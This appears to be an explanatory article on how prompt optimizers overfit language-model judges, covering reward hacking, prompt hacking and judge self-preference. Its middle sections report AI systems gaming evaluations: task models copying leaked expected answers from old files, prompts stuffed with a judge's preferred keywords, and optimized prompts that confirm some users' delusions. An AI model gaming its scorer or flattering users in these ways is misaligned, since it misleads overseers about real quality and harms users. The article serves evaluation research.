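# Hardening language-model judges that score prompt and text optimization

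## How a language-model judge becomes the target of a search

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for instructions, called prompts, that make a language model do a task better. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and its output depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Finding a good wording by hand is slow and often has to be repeated for the next model. An optimization program automates this work by writing variants, trying them on examples and keeping the ones that score best. The same kind of search can also be applied to a single text, such as an essay or a letter.

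A few lines of code can score answers to arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, but no such code exists for scoring a letter to a customer. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often give the scoring to another language model, the judge. The documentation of DSPy, an open-source library for building and optimizing prompts, suggests checking several properties of a long output, quite possibly with a language model's help. For subjective tasks, the documentation of GEPA, one of DSPy's optimizers, recommends building a judge even when there are no labelled correct answers, and optimizing against the judge's scores and comments.

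### The loop

Imagine an online shop where a language model answers customers' questions. The prompt starts as "Answer the customer's question", and the shop has a few hundred old questions to practise on. A judge rates each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template for such a judge, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number. One round of the search goes like this:

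1. The optimizer, a language model or a procedure built around one, proposes a new prompt.
2. The task model, which will later write to real customers, runs the prompt on a sample of the questions.
3. The judge reads the replies and returns a score for each, often with a written comment.
4. The scores decide whether the new prompt survives. They go back to the optimizer, in many systems together with the comments, and the next proposal builds on them.

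Suppose a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones after 20 days, and the shop's limit is 14. The task model cites the rule and replies that she can't. The judge gives the reply a 6 and comments that it is correct but leaves the customer with no way forward. The optimizer then adds an instruction to the prompt to always offer a way forward. In the next round, the task model invites her to send the headphones in for "individual review", a procedure the shop does not have. The judge has no information about the shop's procedures and gives the reply a 9.

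Nobody in this story cheated, and every part did its job.

The same model or different models can fill the roles. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* recommends using a larger model to rewrite the prompt when the task model is small, since the rewriting takes only a few calls.

### What the judge returns

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, and the coarsest score is pass or fail. A pairwise judge compares two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. *JudgeStealer* (2026) adds listwise judging, which ranks a whole set of outputs. Any of these judges can also receive a reference answer, such as a reply that an experienced employee of the shop wrote to the same question.

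*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-offs between comparing outputs in pairs and scoring each one separately. Six candidate prompts make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. Separate scoring requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. Developers can also turn separate scores into comparisons. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the judge rates each output from 1 to 5, and the output with the higher rating wins the pair.

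### Where the search takes place

The evidence on judges under pressure comes from several kinds of loop, and they differ in what the search changes.

Persistent prompt optimization changes a prompt that will serve all later inputs. Three systems come up repeatedly:

- MIPROv2 is DSPy's version of an optimizer that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced as MIPRO. It drafts a stock of instructions and worked examples, then uses Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that predicts from past trials what to try next, to find a good combination.
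- GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, shows a language model the transcripts, scores and written feedback from a small batch of examples and has it revise the prompt. It draws the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one example, so that the search does not get stuck on a single early favourite.
- TextGrad, from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, treats criticism as a stand-in for the gradients of neural-network training. One model call explains how the output should improve, another works out what that means for the prompt, and a further call rewrites the prompt.

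These differences affect how much information the optimizer gets about the judge. MIPRO's search over combinations uses only scores, while GEPA and TextGrad can use the judge's reasons.

In the DSPy walkthrough, the search in effect copied the scoring criteria into the prompt. The task was to write haiku, and ordinary code scored them on syllable counts, first-person voice, the number of adjectives and articles, and a few other things. The search expanded a one-line prompt into a long list of rules, which included avoiding first-person pronouns, keeping adjectives sparse and using few articles. The score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%. This was harmless because the developers had written the criteria and wanted haiku that met them. When a language model does the scoring, the score also depends on any biases that model has.

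Iterative revision changes a single text and doesn't produce a reusable prompt. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), for example, a judge scored a college-application essay on a four-item rubric and wrote suggestions, and then an author rewrote the essay. They repeated this five times, with the same model serving as both judge and author. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this kind of work instance optimization, and TextGrad can do both this and prompt optimization.

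Best-of-N selection is the simplest search. For each input, the model writes N candidates, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, carrying nothing over to the next input.

None of these loops touches the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning does: it raises the probability of whatever the scorer rewarded, and the change stays in the model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets the approaches side by side. In condensed form:

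| | Training weights | Best-of-N selection | Persistent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which sampled candidate survives | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| What lasts | A new version of the model | The scorer and the selection rule | A text with a version history |
| Usual budget | Computing power, data, a limit on drift | Samples per input | Search effort, length, number of edits |
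| What a person can inspect | Parameters that are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice among them | Every line added or removed |
| Main caution | Training may not find what the model could represent | More samples expose rarer scoring errors | A small edit can change behaviour a lot |

A prompt is the easiest of these to read, but reading it isn't enough to predict how the task model will behave under it. With best-of-N, the drift in outputs, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.2 for eight candidates. A cap on prompt length gives no comparable limit on drift.

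A short edit isn't necessarily safe, because even knowing how far a loop has shifted the output distribution isn't enough to tell how exposed it is to the judge's errors. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0, where the judge wrongly scores the second as 1. The judge's average starts 0.33 too high. A large shift, to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, makes the overrated output less likely and cuts the error to 0.15. A shift about a twentieth as large, to 33%, 40% and 27%, makes that output more likely and raises the error to 0.40.

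### Proxy score and target quality

The judge's score is a proxy score: the quantity that the loop optimizes in place of what people want. Target quality is what the score should measure. Human ratings, tests or exact answers can estimate it, though each of these can be wrong too. For a prompt p, averaged over the questions that customers ask and the replies that the task model gives, the gap between them is

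gap(p) = proxy score(p) − target quality(p)

A judge may already be too generous before any search begins. To separate that from the damage the search does, Wahi also subtracts the gap of the starting prompt p₀:

growth of the gap = gap(p) − gap(p₀)

Suppose the shop's judge and a group of its employees both give the first prompt an average of 7.0. After the search, the judge gives 8.6 and the employees 6.5, so the gap has grown from 0 to 2.1. Judge overfitting is a rise in the proxy score that comes from selecting on that score and is not matched by a rise in target quality. It would also have occurred if the employees' average had stayed at 7.0, because the judge's score would have risen with no improvement in quality. Subtracting the scores only makes sense if they use the same scale, and reporting them separately is useful in any case.

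A large gap can be harmless when only the ranking matters. If a judge adds one point to every reply, it still ranks them correctly, and best-of-N picks the reply a perfect judge would have picked. But with a fixed pass mark, the extra point lets weaker replies through.

What matters is where the errors sit. Wahi works this out for a model that can produce just five outputs, with true values between 0 and 1. One of his imaginary judges is nearly right about the three common outputs but overrates two rare ones. An output that appears 3.5% of the time is worth 0.40 and receives 0.92. Another, which appears 0.5% of the time, is worth 0.10 and receives a perfect 1.00. If F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than a given output, then Fᴺ is the chance that all N samples do, and subtracting the same figure for the next-lower output gives the probability that best-of-N returns this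 one. Working through the formula gives:

| Candidates (N) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With one candidate (N = 1), this judge looks excellent because its average score is within 0.01 of the true value. Using it to select an output helps with up to eight candidates. By a hundred candidates, the selected output is worse than one chosen at random, even though the judge's score has kept rising.

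Another of Wahi's judges gives a score of 0.90 to a worthless output that the model produces half the time. Selecting with this judge brings no initial improvement. Choosing between two candidates already lowers the average true value from 0.31 to 0.18, and choosing among four lowers it to 0.05.

Wahi also runs a rough stand-in for prompt optimization, a search that can shift the probabilities only in one preset pattern and by a limited amount. Against the judge with the rare errors, the search ends at a true value of 0.60 because it cannot put all the probability on the rarest output. Against the judge with the common error, it ends at 0.04. These are exact calculations on an invented example, and Wahi does not claim that real prompts work this way. They show that limiting the search protects against some of a judge's errors but gives no protection against others.

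Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under their assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as best-of-N and related methods search harder. Quality can therefore improve throughout, improve then decline, decline then improve, or decline throughout. The theorem assumes a fixed scorer and a fixed generator, so it doesn't cover a prompt optimizer that reads the judge's comments and rewrites its instructions each round. For such an optimizer, these four patterns are only a useful guide.

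### From a wrong number to a wrong direction

Suppose the shop's judge overrates every reply that offers a way forward by two points, and that one reply in twenty does so under the original prompt. The average score is then 0.1 points too high, which nobody would notice. Once the optimizer has added its line and every reply offers a way forward, the average is 2 points too high. The error grew because the search made overrated replies twenty times as common, even though the judge scores any single reply as accurately as before.

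A judge's good record on ordinary outputs is limited evidence that it will be reliable when a search optimizes for its scores. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but the answers it judged had not been optimized against its verdicts. An error that is too rare to noticeably lower the agreement rate can still determine which prompt the search selects.

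Selection favours lucky scores as well as systematic errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize. A prompt can win because the judge happened to score it too generously on one batch of questions. Fresh questions and repeated scoring reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove a consistent preference, because the same judge rewards it each time. GEPA, for instance, uses a separate set of examples to choose its final prompt but scores them with the same metric, so a prompt that exploits the judge will do well on that set too.

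The next proposal starts from a prompt that already contains the line about ways forward, and if the judge's comments praise that feature, the optimizer may strengthen it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on prompt optimization in production, Wahi (2026) says that a biased judge used once gives a wrong score, but inside a loop it also steers the optimization in the wrong direction. In one of the loops he describes, the optimizer found without any hint that the judge favoured certain keywords, and filled the task model's explanations with them.

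Optimization pressure, or how hard a loop searches, therefore depends on more than the number of candidates. DSPy's lightest GEPA setting evaluates only about six prompts. Six blind samples would include the rarest output in Wahi's example about 3% of the time. An optimizer that receives the judge's reasons for a high score can use them to guide its search, and may need only one try.

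## Documented cases of prompts that overfit their judge

A prompt has overfitted its judge to the extent that selecting prompts by the judge's score raised that score more than it raised the quality the judge was meant to measure. Other failures can produce the same scores but need different fixes.

An optimizer can overfit its training examples even when the judge is perfect. Suppose several of the shop's practice questions concern one kettle, and the optimizer writes the kettle's guarantee terms into the prompt. Replies about the kettle really improve, but other replies stay the same. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which GEPA optimized a prompt for Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks that a program checks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The additions included lessons for specific named tasks, with exact file paths and the strings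 that the checking program looks for. Testing on fresh tasks with the same checker exposes this kind of overfitting, but not overfitting to the judge.

Leaked answers can inflate scores even when the judge makes no mistakes. In some early runs described in Wahi's field report, the task models could open files, and their working folder still held the results of earlier evaluations. The models found the expected answers there and copied them word for word. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the old files and the file tools. On one set of 17 cases, the score dropped from 100% to 35.3%. The copying was discovered because the models passed a faulty test case whose reference answer called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation, a conclusion no honest analysis would reach.

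Some judges misjudge outputs before any search begins. Wahi's code judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory without releasing it, which would crash it under sustained load, while the human expert gave it a 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that contained production credentials and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. Such errors become judge overfitting only when a search starts producing more of what the judge overrates.

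In the table below, an outside check is any measure of quality that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, such as exact answers or human ratings.

| Failure | Same judge, fresh questions | Outside check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge overfitting | The gain persists | Little or no gain | A judge without that preference, or less search against it |
| Overfitting to training examples | The gain shrinks | The gain shrinks | More and more varied examples |
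| Leaked answer key | The gain persists while the key is in reach | Copied answers can pass here too | No access to the key |
| Judge wrong from the start | The error is there under the first prompt | Reveals the error under the first prompt | A better judge |

### The judge's preferred words

Wahi's most direct case of judge overfitting comes from his compliance work, where the loop filled its explanations with keywords the judge favoured. A language model reads a contract clause, decides whether it violates policy, marks the offending passage and explains why. Code compares the decision and the marked passage with those of human contract reviewers, who had already done the same task for each clause. A judge decides whether the explanation means the same as the reviewer's.

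That kind of judge relied heavily on wording. In one case, the model's output matched the reviewer's conclusion that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The model's explanation was that the contractor does not control revenue, while the reviewer had written that this was the wrong type of contract for such a target. Both reasons were valid, but the judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

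The optimizer exploited this weakness with a prompt that wrapped every explanation in a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Unchanged precision is only a partial check. It measures whether the model finds the right defects, but the judge was scoring how the model explains them, and the explanations could have improved while precision stayed the same. The edit itself is better evidence that they didn't, since a preamble of stock vocabulary adds no reasoning. The judge's new score could even be closer to the truth. If the judge had been failing sound explanations for lack of a phrase, some of the new passes were deserved. Human ratings of the explanations before and after the change would show how much of the 80% is false credit, but Wahi reports none. Either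 way, this is judge overfitting, because the score rose by 57 points with no substantive improvement in the explanations.

These rates are probably based on few explanations. Wahi's ten test suites contain between 9 and 100 cases each, and 23.1% is not a whole number of passes in any of them. Three passes out of 13 would give that rate, so it may cover only part of a suite.

Other limits apply to the whole field report. It is one author's account of his own systems, which run on internal infrastructure, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Every pass rate comes from a single run, although he says rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. All the agents, judges and optimizers came from one unnamed proprietary model family, and the keyword weakness could be specific to that family. He found the failures while working on other things, so the report can't show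 how common they are. For the keyword case, it gives before and after results but doesn't show how the gap grew during the search.

### A silent parser and a wrong label

In two more of Wahi's incidents, the search followed a wrong score just as readily, but a better judge would not have prevented either.

An early prototype optimized the judge's own prompt. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the optimization loop rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned unstructured prose. The parser found no ratings in it and silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the new prompt.

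A constant score can have a lower average error than a real judge's scores because it stays near the middle of the scale. If people rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, a constant score of 3 is off by 0.67 points on average, while a judge that gives them 4, 5 and 4 is off by 1.33. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the promotion, but his tally of automatic rejections includes the same incident.

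A program turned the reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for a certain string. When the string was missing, it labelled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was mislabelled this way. The task model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then removed the tax compliance rules from the prompt. The new prompt scored higher and did the job worse, though Wahi gives no figure for the decline.

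The judge applied its label correctly, and the parser worked as programmed. These failures were in the system around the judge, and switching to a stronger model would not have fixed them.

### Prompts that are stricter than the task

There are figures from many more prompts for a related behaviour, which Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, call prompt hacking. PrefPO is also the name of their optimizer, which works by comparison:

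1. It draws two prompts from a pool, and the task model produces outputs with both.
2. A judge compares the outputs against written criteria, picks the better one and explains what the other lacks. It never sees the prompts.
3. The optimizer rewrites the losing prompt in light of the explanation, and the new version joins the pool.

GPT-4o was the task model, and GPT-5 served as both judge and optimizer. The rewriting call continued the judging conversation, so the optimizer's context included the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict.

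Singhal and colleagues tested for prompt hacking on 148 writing tasks with requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a set closing phrase. GPT-4o had failed each task at least once in 20 attempts. PrefPO and TextGrad each ran for 15 rounds on every task's prompt. To detect hacking, Singhal and colleagues counted a prompt as hacking its criteria if it restricted the form of the output more than the criteria require, to make a pass more likely. In one of their two examples, the task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. In the other, TextGrad's prompt banned words that the task allowed.

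The table includes PrefPO-Minimal, a version whose optimizer has an extra instruction to change the prompt as little as possible. The length and repetition figures are averages over all the prompts a method produced, relative to the original.

| | Flagged as hacking | Length relative to original | Rise in repeated three-word sequences | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 12.8% | 1 | – | – |
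| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 times | 1.2 points | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times | 4.4 points | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times | 11.7 points | 84.5% |

One task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a set phrase as its last line. TextGrad's prompt and PrefPO's prompt both reached a perfect pass rate, but TextGrad's was 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's was 350. TextGrad's prompt forbade apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, and told the model to confirm the character code of the final question mark.

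On a separate set of reasoning questions, repetition made up 34% of MIPROv2's prompts and 1.4% of PrefPO's. MIPROv2 fills its prompts with worked examples, which may explain part of the difference.

The hacking percentages are rough. GPT-4.1 flagged prompts by majority vote over three runs, and no person checked the results. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts, including one that only asked for a response in English. GPT-4.1 was told to check every line for extra restrictions, and a prompt almost fifteen times as long gives it many more chances to find one. Singhal and colleagues put more weight on the differences between methods than on the absolute rates.

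The PrefPO paper includes a small human study of prompt quality, but the study did not cover hacking. Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, the company behind PrefPO, rated prompts for ten tasks on readability, how well they specified the requirements, and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's averaged 2.60. Agreement among the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

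Whether a hacked prompt has overfitted anything is also debatable. A text of exactly 65 sentences does contain at least 50, so it meets the criterion, and it is sensible for a writer with a 300-word limit to aim for 250. Singhal and colleagues reply that the extra limits make the outputs worse in ways the checks don't capture. That is plausible for a poem without apostrophes, but they did not rate the outputs. They measured how far optimizers fit prompts to the letter of the criteria, which is close to judge overfitting but can happen even when the judge is right.

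Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO produces less hacking because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so extra restrictions have fewer rounds to accumulate. They also think that comparing outputs leads to more cautious edits than scoring them one at a time. The two optimizers differ in both respects, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. PrefPO-Minimal is a cleaner comparison because it adds only one instruction, which lowered the flag rate by about six points, while the share of tasks with a perfect record fell by almost seven. The GEPA request in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, uses a blunter instruction, a line in capitals that forbids reward hacking and cheating to fit the data.

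### Searches that held up

Optimizing prompts using a language model's judgment can also improve accuracy. Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO on nine sets of reasoning questions without showing the judge the correct answers. The optimized prompts averaged 83.9% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o under a plain prompt, and did better on all nine sets. When the judge could see the correct answers, the average was 87.5%.

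The result has two weaknesses. Where validation questions exist, PrefPO keeps the prompt that does best on them, so exact answers may have filtered out bad prompts at the end. Without labels, additional training examples did not improve performance on questions about ambiguous pronouns. Singhal and colleagues think the judge could not reliably tell which outputs were better. Such a judge may give the search no useful direction, which is a different problem from strongly preferring the wrong thing.

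In Wahi's largest run, on a suite of 100 contract cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimizer used and by 10.5 points on the 19 it never saw. This is fair evidence that the prompt had not overfit its examples, even though 10.5 points on 19 cases amounts to two more passes. But a language model judged both groups, so the gains would be just as similar if the prompt had overfit the judge.

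A prompt can grow without overfitting. In *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'*, Nottingham describes a search in which the task model already answered every question correctly. The optimizer had instructions to find faults in the prompt, so it reported faults that did not exist. It expanded "You are a helpful assistant" into an ever longer description of an adaptive and knowledgeable assistant, while the score stayed at 100%.

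### Reading the exploit

An exploit found by a prompt optimizer has to appear in the text of the prompt, unlike one learned through reinforcement learning. Anyone who opens Wahi's compliance prompt can see the preamble, delete it and go back to an earlier version. This matters because an exploit in a shared prompt can affect every later reply.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll used this property to find exploits. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring and ran GEPA on each. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. In another, the score rewarded agreeing with users' delusions, but only if notes from past conversations showed that the user trusted AI advice uncritically.

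The Word Chain task comes closest to judge overfitting. The task model links words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, and then criticizes its own links. A language model grades the chain with that criticism included in its input. An honest remark about a weak link can lower the score, so the search can favor prompts that make the task model sound confident.

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the same flaws about as often. The prompts described the exploit in a significant majority of cases, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. One GEPA prompt for the delusion task contained instructions to classify users as skeptics or believers, debunk a skeptic's suspicions, and confirm a believer's.

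Next, a language model deleted the exploitative passages from each prompt and kept the rest, including the useful instructions. In general, the proxy score fell, the true score rose, and the task model exploited the flaw less often.

These tests made it easier to spot flaws by reading the prompts, since Biddulph and Carroll had planted the flaws themselves and knew what to look for. In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did, and they suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words.

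In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the prompts optimized by GEPA stated which signals predicted unsafe cases, even though neither the agents' observations nor GEPA's feedback contained the label for those cases. The study also ran the same prompts under changed labellings to test those signals rather than rely on the prompts' text alone.

Reading an optimized prompt can fail to reveal an exploit that the task model already uses without being told to. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so this could continue without the prompt mentioning it. Biddulph and Carroll had to word the task more forcefully before they could see what the scoring encouraged.

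In a few cases, the deletion step removed the main description of an exploit, but other, harmless-looking lines still induced it to some degree. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* gives the example of a list of recommended jargon, including "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Worked examples can also teach a model an exploit without explaining it.

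A prompt can be clear in every line and still have an effect few readers would expect. Agrawal and colleagues inverted GEPA's score to search for instructions that make a model fail. The instructions could add distractions such as trivia, but they had to keep all the information needed for the task and could not contradict it. One such instruction, which left the task description and required answer format intact, cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 76% to 10%.

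An instruction's position can matter as much as its content. Four of Wahi's test cases kept timing out because the model tried to open files without the tools to do so. Adding a line that told it not to, below an older instruction to read a file first, fixed two of them. Putting nearly the same content at the top of the section, with a statement that it took priority, fixed all four.

A prompt's text doesn't always show whether a rule is overfit. Wahi points out that a limit on contract terms may come from a professional standard or from three failing test cases that happened to exceed it, and the wording can be identical either way. Similarly, the shop's instruction to always offer a way forward reads like good customer service, and only someone who knows that "individual review" doesn't exist would see what it leads to.

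Before Wahi's loop applied a proposed edit, a language model checked whether the edit made sense and was general. Six times the model approved an edit that then lowered the measured pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

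## Self-preference: when a judge favours its own model's writing

In Wahi's contract work, the task models, optimizers and judges all came from one model family. A judge in such a setup reads text written by its own model or another in the same family, and it may show self-preference, which means favouring that text more than its quality warrants. Some papers call this self-enhancement.

Much of the later research builds on Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that judges could recognize their own outputs in tasks such as summarizing news, and favoured them. They hypothesized that the recognition partly causes the preference. Nearly all the evidence since then comes from judges evaluating a fixed set of outputs, with no search optimizing text against their verdicts.

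### What a win rate mixes together

Suppose the shop is choosing between two models, A and B, and its judge runs on A. The judge picks A's reply in 70 of 100 comparisons. The shop's employees pick A's reply in 58, so A earned those wins by writing better replies. In another 7, A's reply claims that hygiene law forbids the return of opened headphones. This is false, but the judge has the same mistaken belief and would have accepted the claim from any writer. Only A's phrasing explains the remaining 5. (The example assumes that the judge never errs in B's favour.)

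The 7 and the 5 are both undeserved. Rewording A's replies might remove the 5, but it wouldn't affect the 7, because the judge needs to know the actual rule to correct that score.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used an answer key to measure how much of a judge's self-preference is undeserved. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer over another model's 73% of the time, but its answer was the correct one only 66% of the time. The weaker models underrated their own answers.

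### Subtracting what the outputs deserved

Most tasks that need a judge have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use other judges as a substitute. They model a judge's choice between its own response and another model's using δ, the true difference in quality, and b, the bonus the judge gives its own response.

P(judge picks its own response) = σ(δ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. An unbiased judge would pick the same response with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the average gap over all instructions:

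DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Chen and colleagues measure self-preference by taking the judge's win rate for its own responses and subtracting the win rate those responses get in a majority vote of three other models. On 100 instructions, the majority vote matched human annotators' choices 74% of the time.

Subtracting the reference win rate from the judge's can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the reference verdicts gave them 54.5%, so the Qwen model slightly underrated its own responses. Comparing only the two judges would have suggested self-preference, because the Llama model gave the Qwen responses a win rate of only 50.0%.

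DBG scores are hard to compare across pairs of models. A bonus of 0.4 adds about 10 percentage points to the win rate when the two responses are equally good, but only 1.5 when the quality gap δ is 3, because the better response already wins nearly every time.

A judge can also seem to favour its own responses because it judges poorly. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen models of different sizes with the same large Llama model, and the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen model to 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. They conclude that larger models are less biased and suggest that better judging ability may be the reason. But a judge that chose at random would give its own responses a win rate of 50%. If those responses deserved to win 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points without any favouritism.

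Mahbub and Feng found that the three larger models in their tests judged more accurately overall but lost more accuracy when their own answer was the wrong one. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above because Mahbub and Feng look only at cases where the judge's model has already made a mistake. A capable model that has settled on a wrong answer is likely to find it convincing again.

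### The same answer before different judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in shuffled order and without the writers' names. For each answer:

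Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the writer's own judge

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model's own judge placed the answer higher than the other judges did. All the judges saw the same answer, so its quality cancels out. Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with scores from 0 to 5, subtracting the other judges' average from the score given by the model's own judge. The average ranks in the table below follow from the published win rates and biases.

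| Judge | Own answer's win rate | Average rank, own judge | Average rank, other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
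| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the other judges ranked its answers second on average, so most of those wins were deserved. Its bias could hardly have been larger than 0.97 positions, since an answer can't rank above first. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them in the middle.

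Noise is again a problem for the weakest writers. A judge with noisy rankings places weak answers, including its own, closer to the middle, which may explain part of the Qwen results. It can't explain Sol's results, because the other judges already placed Sol's answers close to the middle.

Self-preference can appear in a judge's rankings but not in its raw scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Raw scores also reflect how strict a judge is with everyone, so a developer who looked only at Terra's scores would miss its self-preference.

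Answer Rank Bias shows that a judge disagrees with the other judges about its own answer, but not which of them is right, and collecting more judgments would not change that. A model that gives an unusual but correct medical answer and then ranks it highly would appear biased. Physicians' ratings could settle such cases, but the physician review was still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published.

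Regression offers another way to separate favour from quality. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tested whether models recognize risks to children in 500 prompts. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the replies. The regression covers 7,489 individual verdicts on replies from five models:

log-odds of rejection = constant + β × (same family) + judge effect + writer effect

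The judge effect accounts for how strict each judge is, and the writer effect for how often each model's replies fail. β measures the remaining difference when the judge and writer belong to the same family. The estimate was −0.350, which cuts the odds of rejection by about 30%. If an unrelated judge had a 30% chance of rejecting a reply, a related judge would have a 23% chance.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call this leniency modest and find that it leaves the comparison between models largely unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6's writer effect is 0.92 above the next-best model's, too large a gap for leniency of 0.35 to close. But the effects for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 lie within 0.11 of one another, so leniency of this size could reorder them. Competing prompts in an optimization run can be that close too.

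### Same model, same family, shared training

A judge can be the same model as the writer, or another model from the same developer. The two can also be related less visibly if the writer was trained on text that the judge's model or a related model produced, even when they come from different companies. The judge's resulting bias toward the writer's text is called preference leakage.

In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it can't separate favour for the family from favour for the exact model. But the figure is too high for judges to be neutral towards a sibling's answer, because averaging the two judges would then give about 0.6 positions. Solving for both effects from the published averages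 gives roughly 1.4 positions for the exact model and 1.2 for the sibling, provided every judge counts equally.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family less consistently. The study collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and writer, the judge chose a related model's responses more often than the annotators and unrelated judges did, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

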